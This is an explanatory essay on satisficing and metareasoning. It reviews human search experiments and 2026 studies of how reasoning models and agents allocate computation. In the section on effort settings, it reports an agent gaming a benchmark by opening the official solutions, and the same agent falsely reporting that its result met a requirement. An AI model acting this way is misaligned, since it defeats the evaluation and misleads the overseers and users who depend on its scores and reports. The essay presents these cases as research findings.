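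The designer of a quantilizer can calculate *q* by dividing the base harm by the largest expected harm that people will accept. To do this, the designer has to estimate how often ordinary actions go badly wrong, including in ways nobody has thought of. If the true base harm is 0.001 instead of 0.0001, a *q* of 0.01 allows an expected harm of up to 0.1, not 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could set its own threshold for quantilizing as it learns about its environment.

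## How far people satisfice in experiments and in the field

Many critics who reject satisficing as a specification for machines accept it as a description of people. Simon's evidence in 1955 was informal. The description is hard to test because a satisficer and an optimal searcher may stop at the same point. A job seeker who holds out for an offer worth 0.8 may have calculated that this is the reservation value, or may just think that 0.8 is good enough.

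### What final choices leave open

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) points out that satisficing makes testable predictions about final choices only if the order of search never changes. If the order can change, a diner who picks the soup from a menu on Monday and the fish on Tuesday could be satisficing both times, because they started reading from different ends of the menu.

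Recent work confirms that final choices reveal little about how a person decided. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly from different subsets of four or five options. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. This doesn't count against satisficing, since the satisficing tenant with four flats also seemed to follow a ranking. The remaining choices could fit many explanations. For example, a person might pick *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*, and *x* when all three are available. No ranking allows this, but drawing up a shortlist and choosing from it could explain it in 12 ways, and one theory of overlooked options could explain it in 11.

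To test whether people satisfice, researchers need to watch them search. In a lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) lists two predictions researchers can check. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined every option. The best value found so far should also predict whether the search continues.

An optimal searcher who faces equal search costs and a known distribution would also pass both tests. To distinguish satisficing from optimal search, researchers have to see how the threshold changes. In optimal search, it should fall as search costs rise, and it shouldn't depend on how many options are left.

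### Provisional choices

Caplin, Dean and Martin had students at New York University choose among sums of money written in words, so that working out the value of each option took effort. For example, "nine minus four plus two minus one" is worth $6. Students chose from 10, 20 or 40 such sums, each with three or seven operations. The instructions showed how common each value was. The average was about $4 and the maximum $35.

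In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and the researchers paid them for their final choices in two random rounds. The students missed the best sum 38% of the time and lost $3.12 per round on average. With 40 sums of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

A second version recorded how 76 students changed their minds. They could switch to a different sum whenever they liked, and the computer paid them for the sum they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They learned which moment only afterwards, so it was in their interest always to select the best sum they had found so far. Almost 70% of the students moved to a higher sum in more than nine switches out of ten, which fits a search that takes one option at a time. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a stopping threshold for each kind of problem, using the 68 students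 whose switches fitted this pattern much better than random switching would.

| Number of sums | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums, and 78% with complicated ones. Stopping at random would match half of the decisions. A rule of searching for a fixed time did badly, because students who found a high sum at once stopped early, while those who kept finding slightly better ones took longer.

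If the students had checked every sum and made arithmetic mistakes large enough to explain their final choices, they would also have switched to worse sums much more often than they did.

Most of these students did satisfice, in the sense that they searched one sum at a time and stopped at a threshold. But their thresholds only partly fitted optimal search. They were lower for complicated sums, as they should be if those sums take more effort to check, but they also rose with the number of sums on the screen, which optimal search doesn't allow. In the ordinary version, the thresholds for simple sums were $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. According to the equation for the reservation value, the first is right if checking a sum is as unwelcome as losing 32 cents, and the second if it is as unwelcome as losing 7 cents, even though the sums were equally hard in both cases.

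Because students were paid according to a randomly chosen moment, the longer they searched, the more likely it was that this moment had already passed. The best threshold therefore falls as the round goes on, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students lowered theirs. They suggest that the students may have followed a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a large selection is a reason to search longer. That is close to Simon's view, although the experiment can't show where the rule came from. Caplin and colleagues also estimated one threshold for all the students facing the same kind of problem, which hides any differences between them.

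### Looking one step ahead

In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues tested which option people examine first. They gave 129 Harvard students games with three projects. In one game, the first project was certain to pay $1, the second had a 9% chance of paying $21, and the third had a 76% chance of paying $10. Before choosing one project, a student could pay $1 to find out whether an uncertain project would pay out.

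Under Weitzman's rule for Pandora's boxes, the student should check the long shot first, because its reservation value is $9.89 and the third project's is $8.68. An agent using a one-step rule, like Russell and Wefald's for computations, treats each check as its last. It starts with the third project, because checking that one alone is worth $5.84 after the fee and checking the long shot alone is worth $0.80. Over five games like this, 63% of first moves followed the one-step rule and 34% followed Weitzman's rule, which is optimal.

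The students clearly did not search in the optimal order. However, the optimal order is worth about $7.11 on average in this game and the one-step order about $7.03, so they had little reason to work out which was better.

A second experiment compared the one-step rule with satisficing. A screen showed eight goods, each with ten attributes worth positive or negative amounts of money. The 388 students could see the first attribute of every good, but had to open a box to see each of the others, and could keep only one box open at a time. In one part, they had 25 minutes to play as many of these games as they liked, and earned the total value of the good they picked in each. Nobody could compute the optimal strategy, which would require tracking 17 quantities at once.

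Gabaix and colleagues simulated three satisficers, which opened boxes in different orders and stopped when a good's known value reached a fixed level. They set each level so that the satisficer opened as many boxes per game as the students did on average, about 26. Across games, the correlation between how long a satisficer searched and how long the students searched was within 0.03 of zero for all three. For the one-step rule, it was above 0.6.

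The value of the leading good affected when students stopped, but the expected gain from opening more boxes had more than four times as large an effect. A satisficer who wants a good worth 40 cents stops on finding one, whether it is far ahead of the others or level with a rival that still has several unopened boxes. The students tended to keep going in the second case, where more information could change their choice. But they also tended to stop once they had opened many boxes, even if more were worth opening, and they would have earned more by spending less time on each game and playing more games.

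These results conflict less with those from the sums of money than they seem to. Within each kind of problem, the sums came from one known distribution and were equally hard to check, so a searcher using the one-step rule would also have had a fixed threshold. Stopping at a threshold is therefore evidence for satisficing, optimal search and the one-step rule, but the threshold's rise with the number of sums counts against the last two.

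The three simulated satisficers were also simple, each using the same aspiration level in every game. A student could have set a higher level after seeing eight promising first attributes. Gabaix and colleagues did find slight evidence that levels changed, since students who had just earned more searched longer in the next game. But an additional $10 in earnings was associated with only about one extra box opened in six games.

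### Eye movements

People rarely shop by opening boxes on a screen, so other researchers have tracked their eyes. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, modelled shoppers who accept a product only if it is satisfactory on every attribute, like Simon's agent with several goals. Their data strongly supported the satisficing stopping rule, and people's opinions of the products they had seen influenced where they looked next. The model also predicted new choices better than a standard model in which one attribute can make up for another, such as a good price for a poor flavour. But the standard model leaves out search, so this result doesn't show that satisficing describes search better than the one-step rule.

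A strict threshold describes people's choices less well when they are in a hurry. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) had 41 hungry students at the California Institute of Technology rate snacks from −5 to 5. They then showed the students sets of 4, 9 or 16 of these snacks and gave them three seconds to choose one to eat. The chance that a student stopped looking for new snacks rose gradually with the rating of the snack in view and never exceeded 50%, even with a second left. A strict satisficer would always have stopped at a snack above their threshold and never at one below it.

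Averaging over students with different thresholds would produce a gradual rise, but it wouldn't explain why students stopped searching no more than half the time after seeing the best snacks. Reutskaja and colleagues favour a hybrid model in which the chance of stopping increases with both the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far. The optimal-search model they compared it with assumes that looking has no drawback, so it predicts that people will look at as many snacks as possible. Its failure to fit the data doesn't count against optimal-search models in which looking does have a drawback.

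People can leave options unexamined even without time pressure. In Thomas, Molter and Krajbich's *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (2021), 49 people chose from sets of 9 to 36 snacks with no time limit. They didn't look at every snack, and 84% of the time they chose the best of those they had looked at. A strict satisficer who hasn't seen everything always chooses the last snack they looked at, but the participants did so only about half the time. They often went back to compare snacks they had already seen.

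Thomas and colleagues found that a version of satisficing in which the chance of stopping rises gradually predicted choices and response times slightly better than the other models did. When they also considered how long people looked at the snack they chose, a different model did best. In that model, evidence for each snack builds up relative to the others, and it builds faster while the person is looking at that snack. This model also has a threshold, but it applies to a snack's lead in evidence over the others rather than to how good the snack is.

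### Bookshops, used cars and taxis

De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, found evidence against satisficing on price among people buying books online, who could visit one shop after another and stop at a good price. In records of what people browsed and bought, the prices they had seen did not affect whether they went on searching, and some went back to buy from a shop they had visited earlier. This contradicts the idea that buyers stop once a price meets a threshold, whether or not they calculated that threshold. The data fitted Stigler's model better, in which a buyer decides in advance how many shops to visit. Buyers may still have been satisficing on something other than price, such as delivery or a shop they trusted.

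Sellers of used cars behave much more like Simon's house seller. In a study of 628 dealers, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) found that nearly all started with a high price, kept it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sold. Artinger and colleagues explain that this produces "cheap twins", two nearly identical cars at the same dealership with different prices because one has been there longer. A standard economic model of competing sellers fitted the average price and the spread of prices, but it didn't predict how the price of a particular car would change.

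The fixed timetable is better evidence of satisficing than the falling price, since an optimiser who is unsure what a car is worth also lowers the price when nobody buys it. A dealer who updated an estimate after every enquiry would sometimes cut the price early and sometimes hold it for longer. But the timetables had been fitted to the market, either by someone or through trial and error. Dealers held their prices for less time where there were more people and more competitors, and where a week without a sale was therefore a stronger sign that the price was too high. Artinger and colleagues also cite experiments in which people come close to the optimal stopping rule once they have had a chance to learn from experience.

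The best-known dispute about aspiration levels in the field concerns taxi drivers. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that New York drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour, and suggested that drivers stop when they reach a daily income target. With a target of $200, a driver who earns $20 an hour on Monday and $25 on Tuesday works ten hours and then eight, for $400 in total. Working eight hours on Monday and ten on Tuesday would bring in $410.

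The economist Henry Farber disputed this. In 2005, he found that drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on how many hours they had worked, not on what they had earned. In 2015, he used far more data, on New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013, and found that drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher. Others defended a weaker form of the idea. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng argued in 2011 that drivers have targets for both hours and income, and Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found in 2021 that recent earnings affect the decision to stop more than money earned early in the shift. Most drivers now seem not to follow a fixed daily target, though they may have one that adjusts during the day. An adjusting target would be closer to Simon's theory, in which the aspiration level changes with experience.

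### Programs that people wrote

People might satisfice only because they lack the time to do the calculations. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2009), in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, removed that obstacle by studying programs that students wrote over two or three weeks. In one task, 41 students wrote programs to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a shop cost 15. The best program buys as soon as it finds a price of 789 or less.

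No student used that rule. About 30 of the programs bought at once if the price was below some level, and otherwise visited a set number of shops and bought from the cheapest. About six used only a price level, such as 800, and five used only a number of shops. So roughly 36 of the 41 programs had an aspiration level for the price. On average, they paid about 5% more than the best program, including the cost of the visits.

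Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 27 of these students to copy their own way of shopping and only 14 to get the best result they could. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the students trying to optimise didn't know how to, or didn't recognise that the problem had an exact solution. The computer could have solved the equation instantly, so the limit was the programmers' knowledge rather than computing power.

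In a harder task, 57 other students wrote programs to set the price and quality of a company's product over 50 periods. Their grades depended on the results, but their average profit was 32% below the optimum. Rosenfeld and Kraus classed about 77% of the programs as following elements of Selten's theory, because they dealt with one variable before the other. That is a generous count, because half of the programs in that group searched for only one of the two values and set the other by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus call a trivial case. The three judges who read the programs also disagreed about how many searched for a price and then for a quality, with one counting 9 and another 23. The experiment is good evidence that people don't optimise even with time and a computer, but weaker evidence for Selten's procedure.

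### Maximisers and satisficers

In popular use, "satisficer" often means a type of person. This use comes from a questionnaire that the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues published in 2002. Its 13 statements cover such things as never settling for second best, checking other television channels while watching a programme and finding it hard to choose a gift. They classed people who agreed strongly as maximisers and the rest as satisficers. Maximisers reported more regret and less happiness, which Schwartz and colleagues took as a warning against always looking for the best.

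Later researchers doubted that the questionnaire measures a single trait. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues, including Schwartz, found that it combines three traits, which are searching through many options, difficulty deciding, and high standards. Only the first clearly describes how someone searches. A seller who refuses anything below a very high price has high standards but still satisfices, and someone who finds decisions painful may take the first acceptable option to finish sooner.

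The link with unhappiness depends on this mixture. Also in 2008, Dalia Diab and colleagues wrote a questionnaire focused on wanting the best, and people who scored highly on it were not noticeably less happy. In 2016, Nathan Cheek and Schwartz proposed that researchers separate the goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching widely for it. Even then, a questionnaire records what people believe about themselves, not whether they stop at a threshold, and a low score may only mean that someone doesn't care much about shopping.

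### Experiments that would separate the theories

The laboratory evidence favours a loose form of satisficing over both the ideal of examining everything and Simon's strict rule. People usually look at some of the options, are more likely to stop once they have found a good one, and pick one of the best they have seen. The one-step rule describes behaviour better than a fixed aspiration level in direct comparisons. Optimal search correctly predicts the direction of some effects, such as lower thresholds when options are harder to check, but not the effect of the number of options or the order in which people examine them.

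A better test would make looking only one step ahead more expensive. Suppose box A costs $20 to open and is equally likely to contain $55 or $65, while box B costs $40 to open and is equally likely to contain $150 or nothing. The player may open both but keep only one prize. A one-step searcher opens A first, because opening A alone gains $40 on average and opening B alone gains $35. The searcher then opens B too, and averages $45 overall. An optimal searcher opens B first, opens A only if B is empty, and averages $55. A satisficer who wants a prize of at least $50 and happens to start with A stops there and averages $40. If people still opened A first with $10 at stake instead of 8 cents, it would be much harder to defend the claim that they search optimally.

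To distinguish a satisficer from an optimal searcher with the same threshold, an experimenter has to change the conditions. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, and each look costs $2. The best threshold is $80, which a satisficer could also reach with enough practice. The experimenter then announces that each look will cost $8, which lowers the best threshold to $60. An optimal searcher should accept $65 in the next search, while a satisficer who learns only from experience should refuse it at first and lower the threshold after several expensive searches.

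## Whether reasoning models spend computation where it pays

Researchers can easily give a language model the same problem many times, change how long it may think, and measure how much it thought each time, which is hard to do with people. In 2026, several groups used this method to test whether models think longer when it is worthwhile.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. When the model produces a marker that ends the working, it gives its answer. Users can limit the number of tokens or choose an effort setting such as "low" or "high". A model that works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, can also use more computation by taking more steps.

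Russell and Wefald's value of computation for another 1,000 tokens is the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, minus the cost of the tokens. Suppose a model is working on four questions.

| Question | Points | Chance of success now | Chance after 1,000 more tokens | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 80% | 3 |
| B | 2 | 10% | 60% | 1 |
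| C | 10 | 95% | 96% | 0.1 |
| D | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the model loses half a point for every 1,000 tokens it uses, it should think more about A and B and stop working on C and D. If it has only 1,000 tokens left, it should use them on A. More thought won't help with D, even though it is the hardest question and carries the most points. A satisficer that works on each question until it is 90% sure of the answer would stop on C but keep working on D until its tokens ran out.

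A reasoning model can use computation poorly because it misjudges when more is worthwhile, or because it judges this correctly but doesn't act on it. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

### An exam with one budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their points at the start and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could skip questions, answer them in any order or return to them later. The models were two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

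The table gives the correlation between the number of tokens a model used on a question and the question's place in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and a negative correlation with place means that later questions got fewer tokens.

| Questions in the exam | Place in the exam | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
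| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until the budget ran out. In the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

This would do little harm if the early questions were also the best ones to attempt. To check, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the questions it solved by points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that models chose to work on overlapped 59% with the top of this ranking, the same as a random choice would give, and 76% with the earliest questions. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even when given them separately with the larger token budget.

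The order of the questions could therefore affect scores substantially. When the easiest questions carried the most points, the DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hardest questions first than with the easiest first.

Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions. In the longest exams, the share of questions the smaller models worked on rose from 40% to 54%. But the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort more evenly without directing it towards the valuable questions. The standard prompt ended by telling the models to think through each question carefully, which may have discouraged them from skipping any, but a hint that they could skip questions made only a small difference.

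The models failed to use the points even though the prompt stated them. The number of tokens each question would take was harder to predict. Still, every model scored lower on 20-question exams than when it answered the same questions separately with the budget split equally among them. The gap averaged 5 percentage points, although separate prompts also keep questions from interfering with each other.

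None of the seven models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other experiments have offered models money instead of points, with inconsistent results. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found no significant effect on performance and attributes this to models being unable to adjust their effort, since each query triggers a fixed process. That explanation can't be right for reasoning models, which vary a great deal in how much they write. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the effects differed between models. The prospect of losing money raised effort more than the prospect of gaining it for every model except Llama 3.

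Models don't reliably work harder just because more is at stake, but they can do better work when a prompt directly asks for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) added a statement to the prompt about how important it was to perform well. This improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and judges preferred the result 77% of the time.

### Forecasting the cost

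The exam let models change course partway through, but *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) made them commit in advance to which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. It tested 20 models, including frontier ones, on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. Ten of the models took the test both with and without extended reasoning. Each model's budget was a fraction of the tokens it had needed to attempt every problem. The study compared each model's plan with the best plan for someone who knew which problems the model could solve and how many tokens each would take.

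Only the choice and order of problems mattered under one scoring rule, while another made the token allocations binding. Under the binding rule, a model that set aside 1,500 tokens for a problem that had taken it 2,000 would score nothing for that problem and lose the 1,500. The plans did much worse under this rule. Models also made budgeting errors on sets that contained only problems they had already solved. Since none of these problems was impossible for them, they were misjudging how many tokens a solution would take, and not only how likely they were to find one.

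Some of this error may be unavoidable, because the scoring used one recorded attempt at each problem and a model's token use can vary between attempts. Extended reasoning helped some models make better plans but not others.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a learner could pay to consider more complicated patterns, separates judging from acting more clearly. They tested general-purpose language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on cases where paying was the best decision. In 53% to 65% of these cases, depending on the model, the model's predictions had already moved towards what the more complicated pattern implied. But when the researchers asked for a decision, ten of the thirteen versions never chose to pay.

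The researchers then told the models how much they would gain per round by paying. Eleven versions became more likely to pay when the gain was larger but almost ignored the price and the number of rounds left, like a satisficer with a fixed threshold for the gain. Three models corrected this when given time to reason. When the models weren't told the gain, only one finished its reasoning, and it still couldn't estimate the gain from the examples.

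### When people and models give up

People also have to decide when a hard problem is no longer worth the effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared existing records of people and six open models working on the same problems. The models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and two sizes of gpt-oss. The main test used puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another.

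Models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Wang had only one attempt per puzzle from each model, so the 26% figure compares different models on the same puzzle.

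Some of the people who failed gave up early, while others worked hard. The typical failed human attempt involved 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length.

A satisficer with a fixed standard would produce the models' pattern of short successes and long failures. But a long failure isn't necessarily a mistake. If another 10,000 tokens give a one-in-five chance of solving a valuable problem, they may be worth using even though most such attempts will fail. To find out whether the extra tokens are worth using, Wang proposes giving the same model different token limits, chosen at random, on the same problem and measuring how much its chance of success rises with the limit.

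The difference between people and models may also depend on the task. When Wang analysed the two groups separately on a test of reasoning about relations, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both, though each model made only five to eight mistakes. Wang did not test any closed frontier models.

### Working on after the right answer

Models can also continue for too long after reaching the right answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, give an example of a model that reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They tested three small models, including Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems. In over half of the cases, each model kept going after first reaching the right answer.

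The researchers argue that models carry a usable signal of when to stop, which the normal way of generating text hides. Normally, a model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Their method develops several lines of working side by side and keeps those whose tokens have been most probable on average. The lines that survived were short, and when the marker that ends the working appeared among the likely next tokens, it tended to rank first. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with normal generation and 92% with this search, while the average response fell from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. (This doesn't count the lines that the search discarded.)

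They then trained models using a version of this search to generate two of every eight practice answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's responses became 47% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On a harder competition, its responses became 45% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%. The trained models kept most of the search's reduction in length without running the search.

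This is good evidence that a model's probabilities contain information about which lines of working are worth following. It is weaker evidence that a model can detect when to stop, because the search finds the signal by comparing several lines, which a model writing only one cannot do. A model also can't see the answer key, so some of the 452 extra tokens might have been reasonable checking. But checking carries a risk too. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a correct answer after reasoning for a long time.

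### Recognising a simple task

Agents can waste computation by reading files and running tests that the task doesn't need. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that reviews a whole website project before replacing one icon. Yin and Feng propose that agents estimate how large a task is, try the smallest plan that might work, and look at more files only if a check fails.

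On 121 simulated editing tasks, this procedure used 85% less computation than reading everything first and succeeded just as often. But the simulation involved no language model, and Yin and Feng wrote the read-everything procedure themselves, so the 85% is weak evidence of how much real agents waste. They also ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, three times on each of five tasks in a real software library of ten files. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only one to four files on average. The proposed procedure used 18% fewer tokens than the instruction to read everything first and 4% fewer than an ordinary prompt, with large variation between tasks. Yin and Feng call this test a case study.

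*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) provides better evidence about current models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models at different effort settings, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6. To measure waste, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the outcome. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took 28 steps instead of 15.

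An effort setting therefore works more like a multiplier on the model's computation than a limit it can stay below. Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

Higher effort usually solved more tasks, but not always. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the model solved five tasks it had failed at the lower setting and failed eight it had solved. Each agent ran each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that chance could explain reversals like these, so they are not good evidence that extra reasoning made the model worse.

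Some of the benefit of high effort came from looking up the answer. In the original software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the official solution in 16% of cases at low effort and 75% at the highest effort. After the researchers removed the solutions and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%.

### Limits and checks

The simplest remedy is a fixed token limit. The model has no aspiration level and does not weigh gains in accuracy against extra computation as it works, so the limit depends on the judgement of whoever sets it. The best limit depends heavily on how much each extra token is penalised. *When More Thinking Hurts* found that, with no penalty, it was worth thinking until accuracy peaked. With a moderate penalty, the best limit was about 6,000 tokens, which halved the computation and lowered accuracy by about 6%. With twice that penalty,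 the best limit was about 2,000 tokens. A stopping rule based on several signals did better than a fixed limit, reaching 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation.

Sun and colleagues tested a satisficing rule in which the agent starts at the lowest effort, stops if its answer passes a correctness check, and otherwise tries again at a higher setting. For example, if low effort uses 1 unit of compute and solves 70% of tasks, while high effort uses 5 units, then starting low uses 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 units on average, half as much as always using high effort. But if low effort solves only 10% of tasks, starting low uses 5.5 units on average, and the agent should go straight to high effort.

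In the experiments, this rule solved at least as many tasks as the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and it was cheaper for most of the proprietary models. The first result is expected because the rule ends at the highest setting if the lower ones fail. The saving is more informative because the rule doesn't need to predict how hard a task is, and models could not reliably choose the right setting from a description of the task.

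Satisficing needs a reliable check, which a user may not have. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's own test showed that it did not. An agent relying on that report would have stopped with a wrong answer. Yin and Feng's procedure has the same weakness because it also satisfices.

A designer can also calculate how good an answer must be before a model stops. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies models that repeatedly revise an answer and stop when its score reaches a threshold. The paper sets the threshold by weighing the value of a better answer against the cost of another revision. The threshold rose as good answers became more valuable. When their value was low, the threshold was lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the other two models, because Haiku's revisions cost more.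 The model satisfices, but its threshold comes from metareasoning, much as McCall's job seeker gets an acceptance level from the cost of search.

### Learned stopping rules and controllers

A model can also learn how much to think. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response by choosing to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. On a set of easy mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on, it used 76% fewer tokens. Its answers were more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one, which suggests that it used the shorter modes for easier problems. This is closer to metareasoning than to satisficing, because the model predicts how much thought a problem needs and has no standard that the answer must meet. But difficulty alone doesn't determine the gain from thinking, as question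 D shows.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter controller. At breaks between paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses an instruction for the model: continue, be brief, skip to the essentials or finish. It was trained by trial and error, with a reward for right answers and a bonus for short ones. The controller raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 4.7 percentage points over seven benchmarks and made its responses 53% shorter. Without further training, it also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.9 points and halved its response length. It made a 32-billion-parameter model's responses 46% shorter on four benchmarks but did not improve accuracy.

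The controller has learned a form of metareasoning, since its training made it trade accuracy against length without giving it a threshold for an acceptable answer. But the bonus applied only to correct answers, and a wrong answer received the same penalty whatever its length. Training therefore did not reward the controller for stopping early on problems the model couldn't solve.

### Agents that plan their own computation

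*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to metareasoning as Russell and Wefald described it. It presents an agent, developed at Meta, with a controller that assigns work to other copies of the model. The controller summarises what the work has established, proposes several next steps, judges which is worth the computation it would use given the remaining budget, and then assigns that step or stops. It judges in words, without calculating an expected gain. The controller's own calls to the model count towards the budget.

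The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning problems and rebuilding computer programs. They compared the planning agent with a simpler one that could assign the same kinds of work but chose each step in a single call. With the largest budgets, the planning agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 4 percentage points on average. When rebuilding programs with the largest budget of 1,200 calls, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with planning and 63.7% without.

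Separate assessment also made it easier to recognise good work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in its own proofs, it rated a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The difference was much smaller for the other two models. This matters for satisficing because an agent has to recognise a good answer to know when to stop.

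The two agents had the same budgets but used different amounts of them. On the programs, the agent without planning used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls with GPT-5.5, while the planning agent used nearly all of its budget with every model, so some of the planning agent's advantage may come from making more calls. But extra calls alone did little with Opus 4.8, where the agent without planning doubled its calls as its budget grew and gained less than 3 points.

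These results show that planning can help an agent use a large budget, but they don't show that the agent stops when more work is no longer worthwhile. Planning can also lower an agent's score. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the planning agent scored 56.6% on the programs, while the simpler agent scored 62.7%.
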